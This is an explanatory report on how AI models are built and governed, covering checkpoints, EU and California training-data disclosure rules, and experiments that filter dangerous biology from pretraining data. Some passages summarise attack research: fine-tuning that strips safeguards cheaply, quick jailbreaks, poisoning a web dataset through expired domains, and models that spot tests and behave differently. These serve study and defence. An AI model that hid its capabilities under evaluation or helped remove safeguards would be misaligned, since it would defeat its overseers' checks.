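# Changing how AI is developed: training data, checkpoints, model release and research practice

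## What are the stages of AI development, and where can they be changed?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents instead of writing its rules by hand. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the model's predictions. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers can use the model only through the developer's service. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. Frontier models are those at or near the highest general capability reached so far.

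AI development happens in stages, from collecting data to monitoring a model in use. Researchers, companies and legislators have proposed changes to nearly all of these stages, hoping to make models safer or better behaved. Some proposals change what happens within a stage, such as which documents a model learns from. Others require someone to approve the move from one stage to the next.

### One model from start to finish

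Frontier AI companies publish little about how they train their models. The training of Olmo 3, a family of models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, is easier to follow because the institute released the training data, code and snapshots (saved copies of a model in training) along with the weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step.

The team started with about 9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of cleaned text, including web pages and academic PDFs. It removed duplicates, repeated documents that it rated highly, and produced a mix of roughly 6 trillion tokens. Training a full-sized model on every candidate mix would have been too expensive, so the researchers trained small models and compared their scores. Small models often do no better than chance on hard tests, so to get a usable signal the team pooled scores across related tasks,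 devised substitute measures that work for small models, and enlarged or dropped the noisiest tests. A developer that wants to try data filtering (removing selected documents or words before the model learns from them) has to decide on it at this stage.

Pretraining comes next. In this first and largest training stage, the model learns to predict text. The developer has to decide beforehand how large the model will be and how much computing to use. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in a little over six weeks. Midtraining, a shorter stage on selected material, used 100 billion tokens per run. The Olmo 3 team chose this material to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and included sample instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. The team did two runs in parallel, merged the results and tested them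 to choose a final version. About one more day of training on long documents increased the amount of text the model can take in at once.

A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably answer a question or decline one. Post-training turns it into an assistant. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step, the team first trained the model to imitate example answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. The final step was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and each attempt gets a score, often from a program that checks the answer. The scores are used to adjust the model's weights. Developers usually also use post-training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning is the general term for training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, and anyone who has the weights can do it.

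The whole run took about 56 days on 1,024 chips and cost $2.75 million, assuming a price of $2 per chip per hour. Post-training began after about 47 days. A developer who finds a fault in the data after that point can repeat five-sixths of the run or try to cover the fault with more post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. At that price, more post-training will usually look more attractive than repeating the run.

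Once the Allen Institute had published the weights of Olmo 3, it could no longer control who used the model or how. The later stages are easier to see in a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, for example to write code or run experiments. It can begin well before public release, and it overlaps with testing. Developers publish a report called a system card with a new model, and the contents list of one from Anthropic gives an idea of what the company examines: malicious use of the model as an agent, attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads, reports from pilot use, monitoring of internal deployment, and a review of the training data.

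The company then decides which users get which version of the model. Anthropic (2026) released one new model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for general use with added safeguards and Claude Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners. After release, the developer monitors the model for misuse and for failures that the tests missed, and what it learns can change its view of the next model. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from very low to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

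The developer makes nearly all of these decisions. Its research teams choose the data and the training method, and its management decides on internal use and release. Outside testers supply evidence, as the nonprofit METR did for Fable 5.1. Other people make few decisions until after release, when businesses build products on the model and users start using it.

### What makes a checkpoint

Every stage already ends in a decision, usually about whether the model is good enough. A checkpoint is a stricter kind of decision, in which development may continue only if a named person or body accepts specified evidence. (Engineers also use the word for a saved snapshot of a model.) A checkpoint of this kind is defined by the evidence required, who judges it, their power to stop the next step, and the consequence if the evidence falls short, such as a delay, extra safeguards or the end of the project.

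Aviation has a checkpoint of this kind. As an article in Lawfare points out, the US Federal Aviation Administration must approve a new airplane before it flies. The agency judges the manufacturer's test results and refuses approval if the aircraft fails. The same article welcomed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, more computing than any model had used until then. Officials could review these reports, but the order gave nobody the power to stop a developer, even if a report was alarming. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

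Who decides also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards it will require. Such a policy can specify the evidence and the consequence, but the company judges the evidence about its own models and also bears the cost of any delay.

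### Acting early and acting late

The argument for acting early is that a refusal added in post-training leaves the model's underlying knowledge in place, so a determined user may find a way around it. A user can't unlock a capability the model never learned, although someone with the weights may still try to teach it. Releasing the weights increases the risk because nobody can recall them, their safeguards are easier to remove, and people can use them where no developer is watching.

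In the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*, David Janků adds several reasons to distrust tests run just before release. Some failures appear only once a model is in use. People got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its launch, for example. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, and in one case he cites, this cost as little as $200. A capable model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. And a model that fails its test still exists on the company's servers, where someone can steal it or accidentally release it. Janků therefore wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build and to require safety guarantees before development starts.

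His examples come from early chatbots, but newer evidence lends more support to one of his points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment. His remedy is harder to defend. A guarantee made before training would have to rest on a forecast, because there is no model to test yet, and new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably.

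The argument for acting late is that harm depends on how a model is used, which nobody can see at the early stages. Much of what worries governments is dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate work and serious harm. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may need the same page of virology, and a developer choosing training documents can't know which of them will use the model. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer that follows the chain of actors from chip manufacturers to end users, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) offer a rule of thumb: "More Upstream Interventions are More Blunt." They warn that a measure restricting offensive capabilities may also degrade beneficial ones. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling which systems get built becomes less feasible as the number of advanced developers grows, so they urge more work on preparing society for capabilities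 that will spread anyway.

Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that restrictions on release fall on companies that make tools rather than on the people who misuse them. These restrictions also depend on a single point of control, which one breakthrough in cheap training could remove. Someone planning a biological attack needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so they would rather screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI. By their estimate, the most capable models are at most a few months ahead of what is publicly available, so holding a model back gains little time. They accept that good evaluations before release could give defenders a head start. The value of those few months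 depends on whether anyone uses them to patch software or set up the screening, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has a poor record on such work.

Developers can intervene at both early and late stages. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described developers combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, and judged that the combination strengthens protection against misuse. The two approaches compete mainly for money and political attention.

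### Governing models or governing uses

The same disagreement exists in law, over whether to regulate models or what people do with them. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University lays out the positions. Supporters of regulating models argue that action at training and release can reduce misuse everywhere downstream, and that some outputs are harmful in themselves, so the developer can prevent them most efficiently. Critics answer that such rules don't work and that they hold back research, competition and useful products. The essay describes many of the criticisms as compelling, though it aims to structure the debate rather than settle it.

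Their own argument rests on a distinction between a hazard, a possible future harm, and a harm that has already occurred. A developer can remove one hazard after another from its model without reducing harm, because harm comes from how models, people and institutions interact. They give the example of Hurricane Katrina, where the broken levees led to a $14.5 billion flood-control system, even though weakened public services and crumbling infrastructure had also helped make the flood so deadly. They therefore argue that policymakers should start with a particular harm and work backwards to every place where someone could reduce it.

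The paper applies this approach to sexual images that people make or share without the subject's consent. Some of the work belongs very early in development. Real images of this kind in a training set already violate the subject's privacy. A firm that assembles datasets can remove them once, with help from organisations that victims trust, instead of leaving the task to the developer of each model trained on the set. Model developers can test for and block synthetic images of real people. Much of the remaining work falls outside AI development, to payment companies, search engines and the websites that host the images.

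The essay calls model evaluations and mitigations "necessary" but insufficient, and it cites work from the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that data-level measures may be highly effective against certain harms from open-weight models. Its example, image abuse, is unusually well suited to its method of working backwards from harm. Such abuse is common and victims can report it, so a regulator can find out whether a measure has helped. The case for acting on a hazard before any harm occurs is much stronger for rare catastrophes, which leave no such record.

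### Where existing rules apply

Laws and standards do not follow the stages of development neatly. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) compares three prominent frameworks. The US standards institute NIST organises its framework by function, the EU's AI Act is organised by level of risk and each company's role, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 is organised by a cycle of management tasks. To find out which stages each one affects, a reader has to check it provision by provision.

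The MIT AI Risk Initiative has tried something similar on a large scale, using a language model to read the documents. They come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and similar documents maintained by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues ran the pilot, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2025). According to CSET, they compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950. An update that CSET announced in April 2026 took the total past 1,000 and added classification by stage of development.

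*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) explains how the project scores documents on their coverage of risks. A document gets 1 if it never mentions a risk, 2 if it has a few sentences on the risk without specific measures, and 3 if it gives explicit measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more. It has to address the risk itself, so a description of an oversight board does not count as coverage of governance failure unless the document explains how the board might fail. The project takes six stages, from "Plan and Design" to "Operate and Monitor", from a classification by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation.

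Documents mention risks most often when discussing deployment, or operation and monitoring, and less often when discussing how data is collected and processed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative calls this a "post-hoc framing" and recommends more attention to risk at the data stage.

The count gives that recommendation only modest support. Most of the documents are American and federal, and many are proposals that never became law. The initiative's own *AI Governance Map* cautions that the language model tends to find coverage wherever governance-related wording appears, and a systematic validation study is still under way. A mention may also have little substance. Hung and colleagues examined 684 federal documents and found that, for nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it reached the top score. Legislators who agree with the Knight Institute essay that harm arises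 in use would also probably emphasize deployment.

The data stage may be less neglected than it looks for another reason. AGORA typically leaves out general laws that happen to affect AI, and some of those apply directly to data collection. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that gathered billions of photographs from the web. People sued it under the privacy laws of Illinois and several other states, and the case settled for $50 million.

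## What should developers record and disclose about their training data?

People could sue Clearview only once they knew it had their photographs. Outsiders know much less about the data behind most language models. Researchers have therefore asked developers to keep a record of each dataset and publish at least part of that record. The European Union and California now require developers to publish a short version.

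### What a dataset record contains

The best-known proposal is *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018). It adapts a practice from electronics, where every component comes with a datasheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Dataset creators would answer a long list of questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and who maintains it. Gebru and her colleagues recommend that creators read the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans.

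Each kind of answer lets an outsider check something different. A record of the data's origin covers how and when the creators acquired it and whether it came through a third party. With web addresses and dates, a researcher can look up the same pages. A licence sets the conditions of use, which anyone can compare with the terms the original author chose. The creators should also report whether people knew about the collection, the exact words they consented to, and how they can withdraw. Someone whose photograph is in the set can compare this with what happened. If the creators describe how they sampled from a larger collection and what they removed, a researcher can work out which groups or subjects are missing. A list of known faults covers errors, duplicates and confidential material, and anyone with a copy of the data can look for more.

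Gebru and colleagues warned that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains. They also wanted people to fill it in by hand, because they hoped that answering the questions would make them think. Filling it in by hand is realistic for a collection of face photographs, one of their two worked examples. But nobody has read the trillions of words in a pretraining set, so many of the answers have to come from automated scans.

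*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that no training dataset enter an organisation's registry without a datasheet. This would be a simple check, as long as someone reads the datasheets and can reject bad ones.

### What audits of existing datasets found

Records of training data are often missing or wrong. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) describes an audit of 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data, containing 1,858 datasets. Legal and AI experts traced the datasets back to their sources and compared the licences with those listed on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted more than 70% of licences and had an error rate of more than 50%. Even a careful developer who relies on such a site can end up using material in a way its author forbids.

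Permission can also change after collection. Websites can ask crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically) to stay away through a file called robots.txt, which crawlers can ignore, or in their terms of service. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the same initiative examined about 14,000 web domains that supply widely used training sets. Within a year, websites had used robots.txt to close off about 5% of the text in C4, a common collection of web pages, and over 28% of the text from C4's most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. A useful record therefore gives the date of each crawl and the permissions in force on that date.

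LAION-5B shows what can happen when nobody checks a dataset thoroughly before release. In 2022 the German nonprofit LAION released a list of 5.85 billion links to web images, with their captions. Developers trained image generators on it, including versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,200 entries that he suspected were child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset, and in August 2024 it released a version without 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. By then other people had copies of the original, and developers had already trained models on the images.

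Much of Thiel's search compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse material. Those databases existed in 2022, so running the same check when the images were collected could have caught many of them, though not those that nobody had reported yet. Only vetted organisations can use the databases, so a small nonprofit would have needed a partner. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends such partnerships for people who assemble datasets. Thiel could investigate only because LAION had published its list. A company that crawled the same websites privately could have collected the same images without any outsider finding out.

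### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including providers of open-weight models, to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form, which covers all training from pretraining to fine-tuning. California's AB 2013 (reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*) requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data on their websites.

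| Subject | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | One of three ranges for each type, such as text or images | Number of data points, which can be a range |
| Public datasets | Names and links for large datasets, a general description of the rest | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Licensed data | Yes or no, and the type of data | Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets |
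| Scraped websites | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Collection dates, but no list of websites |
| Data about people | Whether the developer trained on user data, and from which services | Whether the data includes personal information |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it | Whether the developer used it |
| Copyright | Steps taken to respect opt-outs | Whether the data includes protected material |
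| Cleaning | Measures to remove illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why |

Some of the EU fields reveal very little. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the 5.5 trillion tokens that the larger Olmo 3 model trained on would fall in the same range as a dataset a thousandth of the size. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission for adopting the advocacy group's categories but replacing precise quantities with broad ranges. The list of domains is probably the most useful field, because a publisher can look for its own website. Small companies have to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

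The template is also a poor guide to safety. The field on illegal content covers child abuse images and terrorist material, but the Commission excludes "data selection practices" from it. A developer that removed dual-use virology papers wouldn't have to disclose that. In California the developer would have to state the purpose of any cleaning, though only in a high-level summary. The EU's separate safety duties for the most advanced models apply whatever a summary contains.

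The EU duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duty on 2 August 2026 and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the recent amendment postponing other parts of the Act did not change these powers.

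AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) notes that it may also apply to companies that substantially modify someone else's model. The law exempts certain security, aviation and defence systems but has no exemption for trade secrets. The law firm Davis+Gilbert observes that it also doesn't set a penalty.

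### How developers have complied

In the first months, the largest developers mostly ignored the EU form. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found four summaries, all from smaller developers, and a similar document from Microsoft. In March, an article in the online magazine Tech Policy Press suggested that the companies were taking advantage of the year in which the Commission couldn't yet punish them.

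The deadline prompted developers to publish more summaries. At the beginning of August, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reported 39 summaries assessed and 20 missing. By 2 December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need one but had none, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The list of missing summaries is preliminary, partly because a model derived from another may not need its own.

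The lab grades summaries using 242 questions. Each answer earns zero, half or full marks, and important questions count for more. The lab gives one grade for transparency (how clear and complete the information is) and another for usefulness (whether someone can find and act on it).

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
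| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

The low grades come from basic omissions. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so nobody could look up which pages they had used. Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a certain date. xAI's summary for Grok didn't mention removing child abuse images. In the earlier study, Blankvoort and colleagues found that Microsoft answered a question about its use of public data by saying that it follows the relevant laws on personal information.

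But a summary can get a good grade without telling readers much. The image company Bria got a B+ and an A for a summary that described only licensed data, for which the template requires very little information. The graders also had no access to the training data, so they couldn't check whether the answers were true.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published similar documents under California's law. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings as general, with no details about particular datasets. xAI sued the state instead. A federal judge refused to block enforcement, according to AI CERTs' *California's Data Transparency Law*.

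Any improvement in the EU summaries now depends on the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the Commission questioned more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that hadn't published a summary. Companies that don't answer risk a fine.

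Voluntary disclosure is not much better. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, 20 of them about data. The average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. New indicators and newly added companies may explain part of the fall, but the team also found that some companies had stopped publishing information they used to release. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies tended to score poorly on disclosing both how they acquired data and its basic properties, such as size and language.

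IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Yet four IBM entries appear on the Dublin group's list of models without an EU summary. A company that voluntarily discloses a lot may still fail to publish the summary that the law requires.

### Why developers withhold details

Competition is the reason companies give most openly for withholding details of their training data. The Olmo 3 team trained many small models to find a good mix of data, and a company that publishes its mix gives rivals the result of that work. The Commission accepted this argument and doesn't require companies to disclose the exact mix. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose much more and stay in business, although IBM sells mainly to other businesses and has less of a lead at the frontier to protect.

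Copyright gives companies a stronger reason not to disclose their training data. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) summarises the American cases. In June 2025 two judges in California found that AI companies' use of books for training was fair use, an exception to copyright, though one of them wrote that such copying will often be illegal. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that ROSS Intelligence's use of a competitor's case summaries to train a legal search tool was not fair use. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so it is still unsettled whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use.

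In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled for Anthropic on using books for training but did not excuse its downloading of pirated copies to build a permanent library. The company settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, as Wan and colleagues note, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. If Anthropic had truthfully answered a datasheet's question about where its data came from, it would have named the pirate libraries and helped the authors who were suing. While the law is unsettled, lawyers will usually advise developers to write as little as possible. The AI Accountability Lab's August review found that the summaries didn't mention any of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits.

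The security argument against disclosure is that a list of sources also helps attackers. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated that for $60 someone could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B. The dataset consisted of links to images, and some of the linked domains had expired and were for sale. Keeping the list secret would have made this attack harder, but so would publishing a digital fingerprint of each image, which lets people who download the data reject any image that has changed. They would also lose images that had been harmlessly resized.

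Labs have a stronger reason to keep secret a list of documents they removed as dangerous, since people could use it to find dangerous material. They can still publish their rule for removing documents and how much they removed. These arguments do little to justify hiding a crawler's name, which website owners need in order to block it. The AI Accountability Lab found in August that Mistral's summaries left out the crawler's name.

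### Can anyone verify a summary?

The main objection to public summaries is that outsiders can't check them. A recent European case shows how little a publisher can establish about training data on its own. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles. In a non-binding opinion, Advocate General Szpunar (2026) advised the EU's Court of Justice that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on those articles. He therefore considered the questions about training hypothetical and inadmissible.

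A list of crawled domains may not help a small publisher, whose site could easily fall outside the top 10%. For those cases, the Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used a particular website, but this is voluntary. The Commission is reviewing whether rightsholders can learn enough about training data and may propose legislation in early 2027, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026).

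Testing a finished model from outside can't reliably show which documents it was trained on. If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, it almost certainly learned from a copy, but failing to reproduce a passage doesn't show that it was absent from the training data. Researchers also use statistical tests to look for subtler signs that a model was trained on a document. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that in most settings these tests barely beat random guessing. One reason is that a large model is typically trained on each document only once or a few times.

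A confidential audit is more promising because the auditor inspects the data and publishes only a conclusion, so competitors don't learn the data mix. The AI Office can already demand documents from developers, but the European Commission says the office will not check whether a developer used a specific work.

In The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, the plaintiffs searched the training data on machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI engineers had accidentally erased some of the results after more than 150 hours of searching. OpenAI blamed a change that the plaintiffs had requested. The case shows that outsiders can inspect training data while keeping it confidential, and that auditors should keep their own copy of their findings.

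An auditor still has to know that the data on the machine is the data that trained the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check this. The developer saves snapshots of the model during training and records which data was used between them. The auditor picks a snapshot, repeats the training that followed it and compares the result with the next snapshot. Another test requires less computation. A model fits data especially well just after training on it, so the auditor can check whether a snapshot shows this effect for the documents that supposedly came just before it. The method caught a wide range of attempts to cheat, but the experiments used small models. It also requires the auditor to see the data and code, so it can only supplement a confidential audit.

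It is much easier to verify that a developer used a dataset than that it used nothing else. A few hundred extra documents among trillions of words would have little effect on the snapshots, and an auditor who repeats only some stretches of training could miss them. This matters most for safety, because verifying a developer's claim to have removed dangerous material means confirming that the material is absent. With a fully open model such as Olmo 3, anyone can search the published data for dangerous material. With a closed model, the best available evidence would be a record made at the time of training, checked by an auditor who can search all the data behind it and backed by a penalty for leaving something out.

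## Does removing dangerous material from training data keep a model ignorant of it?

Auditing a developer's claim to have removed dangerous documents is useful only if removing them keeps the model ignorant of their contents, and it may not. The same fact can appear in a textbook, a news story and a forum post, and a filter has to catch nearly every copy. A model might also infer a missing fact from related material, and anyone who has the weights can try to teach it what was removed. Since 2025, several groups have trained models on filtered data to see how much these problems matter. Filtering worked well in experiments on small language models, but had much less effect in a model trained on DNA and in a very large model that is good at writing code.

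### How a filter chooses what to remove

The most thorough public test is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from a training set and trained language models from scratch on the rest.

They started from 24,453 documents that other researchers had collected on biology relevant to weapons. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted key terms from them, such as "pathogen". A program then searched every training document for these terms and passed any document that contained fewer than two. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this first step. Searching for words takes very little computing, even in an enormous collection.

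A keyword list can't distinguish a paper on making a virus more infectious from a leaflet about flu vaccines, so the second step sends the flagged documents to a classifier, a small language model trained to sort text into categories. The team trained it on about 198,000 documents, including examples labelled by experts. It estimates how likely each document is to contain unwanted material, and the filter removes those that score above a chosen threshold. Because the classifier processes only flagged documents, it used 0.83% as much computing as training the main model did.

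The third step replaces the removed text with documents that the keyword list flagged but the classifier then cleared, which keeps the share of scientific text about the same. Without these replacements, a filtered model would learn from less text, and less science in particular, and that alone could explain a low score.

No model in the study had all three steps applied throughout its training. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword list flagged, 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. Models trained on the remaining text repeated a little of it so that they trained on as many tokens as the others. The weak filter handled pretraining data the same way but used the classifier on midtraining data, where it removed and replaced 4.96% of documents. Both filters are crude. The team preferred removing harmless documents to missing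 dangerous ones, so the filters must also have removed a good deal of ordinary biology and medicine.

### What the filtered models knew

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens, a tenth as many as were used to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 model. The team tested them with WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as dual-use virology and bioterrorism. The questions are harmless in themselves, but someone who can answer them probably knows a lot that would help a weapon maker.

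Scores on WMDP can be misleading, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version, in which they presented each option separately and checked which one the model assigned the highest probability. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. On ordinary multiple choice, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but a post-training method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen topic, lowered the scores further. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce scores on general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

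The more important test was whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge. Existing safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. The team fine-tuned its models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had targeted. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents could unknowingly remove that safeguard.

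The attack's ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $70 at the price assumed for the Olmo 3 run. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands. They expect suitable text to be harder to get than computing, since WMDP's documents and questions reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce. But they also say it is poorly understood how the effort put into such a collection affects what a model learns from it. The experiment therefore gives a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, and a better-designed attack might need less training.

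The filter gave little protection once the information was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. Filtered models did well because they could use facts from the abstract that they had never learned in training. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed to use the abstracts, so combining the two methods protects against more kinds of attack. No combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and a supplied document together.

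The team also tried adding false biology to the midtraining data, hoping a misinformed model would be harder to retrain than an ignorant one. The team found no convincing benefit. Fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even text that only resembles biology helps a model guess the answers.

### How much is a 33% reduction?

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, August 2025. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from the training data. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered documents.

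They reported that filtering reduced performance on harmful questions by 33%. On the WMDP test, the unfiltered model answered 33.7% of questions correctly and the filtered model 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the researchers counted only what each model scored above that:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model kept about 67% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Its raw accuracy was 2.9 percentage points lower.

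Subtracting the guessing rate is reasonable, because random guessing would score 25%. But the unfiltered model scored so little above 25% that the experiment can't show much about a model with dangerous knowledge. Each score also has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so if the two errors are independent, the 33% reduction could easily be five or six percentage points higher or lower. The more useful finding is that scores on general knowledge, chemistry and biology, prose and code showed no significant drop after filtering, though the mathematics results were noisy.

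Chen and colleagues also compared several ways of recognising harmful text. They had no labelled documents, so they used a language model to write harmful and harmless examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules about what to flag, did best on these, but it was too expensive to run on a whole pretraining set. A much smaller model fine-tuned for the task did almost as well, and the team used that. When they added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check on real data, the resulting model showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained with no filter, probably because real web pages differ too much from the invented examples. To show that its filter works, a developer therefore has to train a model and test its knowledge, as well as measure how accurately the classifier sorts test documents.

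The team didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge, and it named this as a question for later work.

### Filtering single words

Removing whole documents discards harmless text and misses short dangerous passages in otherwise harmless documents. GPT-2 picked up some French from scattered phrases in English web pages, even though OpenAI had kept mainly English documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore tests filtering individual tokens.

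The study compared masking flagged words with removing them. With masking, the model still reads a flagged word as context, but the training program doesn't adjust the weights for how well the model predicted it. With removal, the program also replaces the word with a blank placeholder. This gives the model less chance to learn about the word from its surroundings, but it breaks up sentences that masking would leave intact.

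Small models can't do anything dangerous enough to measure, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in. They tried to keep a model ignorant of medicine while preserving its knowledge of biology, which is closely related. To recognise medical words, they trained a small classifier that takes little compute to run. It had to judge words in context, since "virus" may appear in a medical paper or in one on computer security. To get labelled examples, they used a tool that identifies which internal features of another language model respond to medical text.

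The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Filtering tokens reduced knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did, when both reduced knowledge of medicine equally. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but did only slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects. When asked common health questions, they often produced fluent nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

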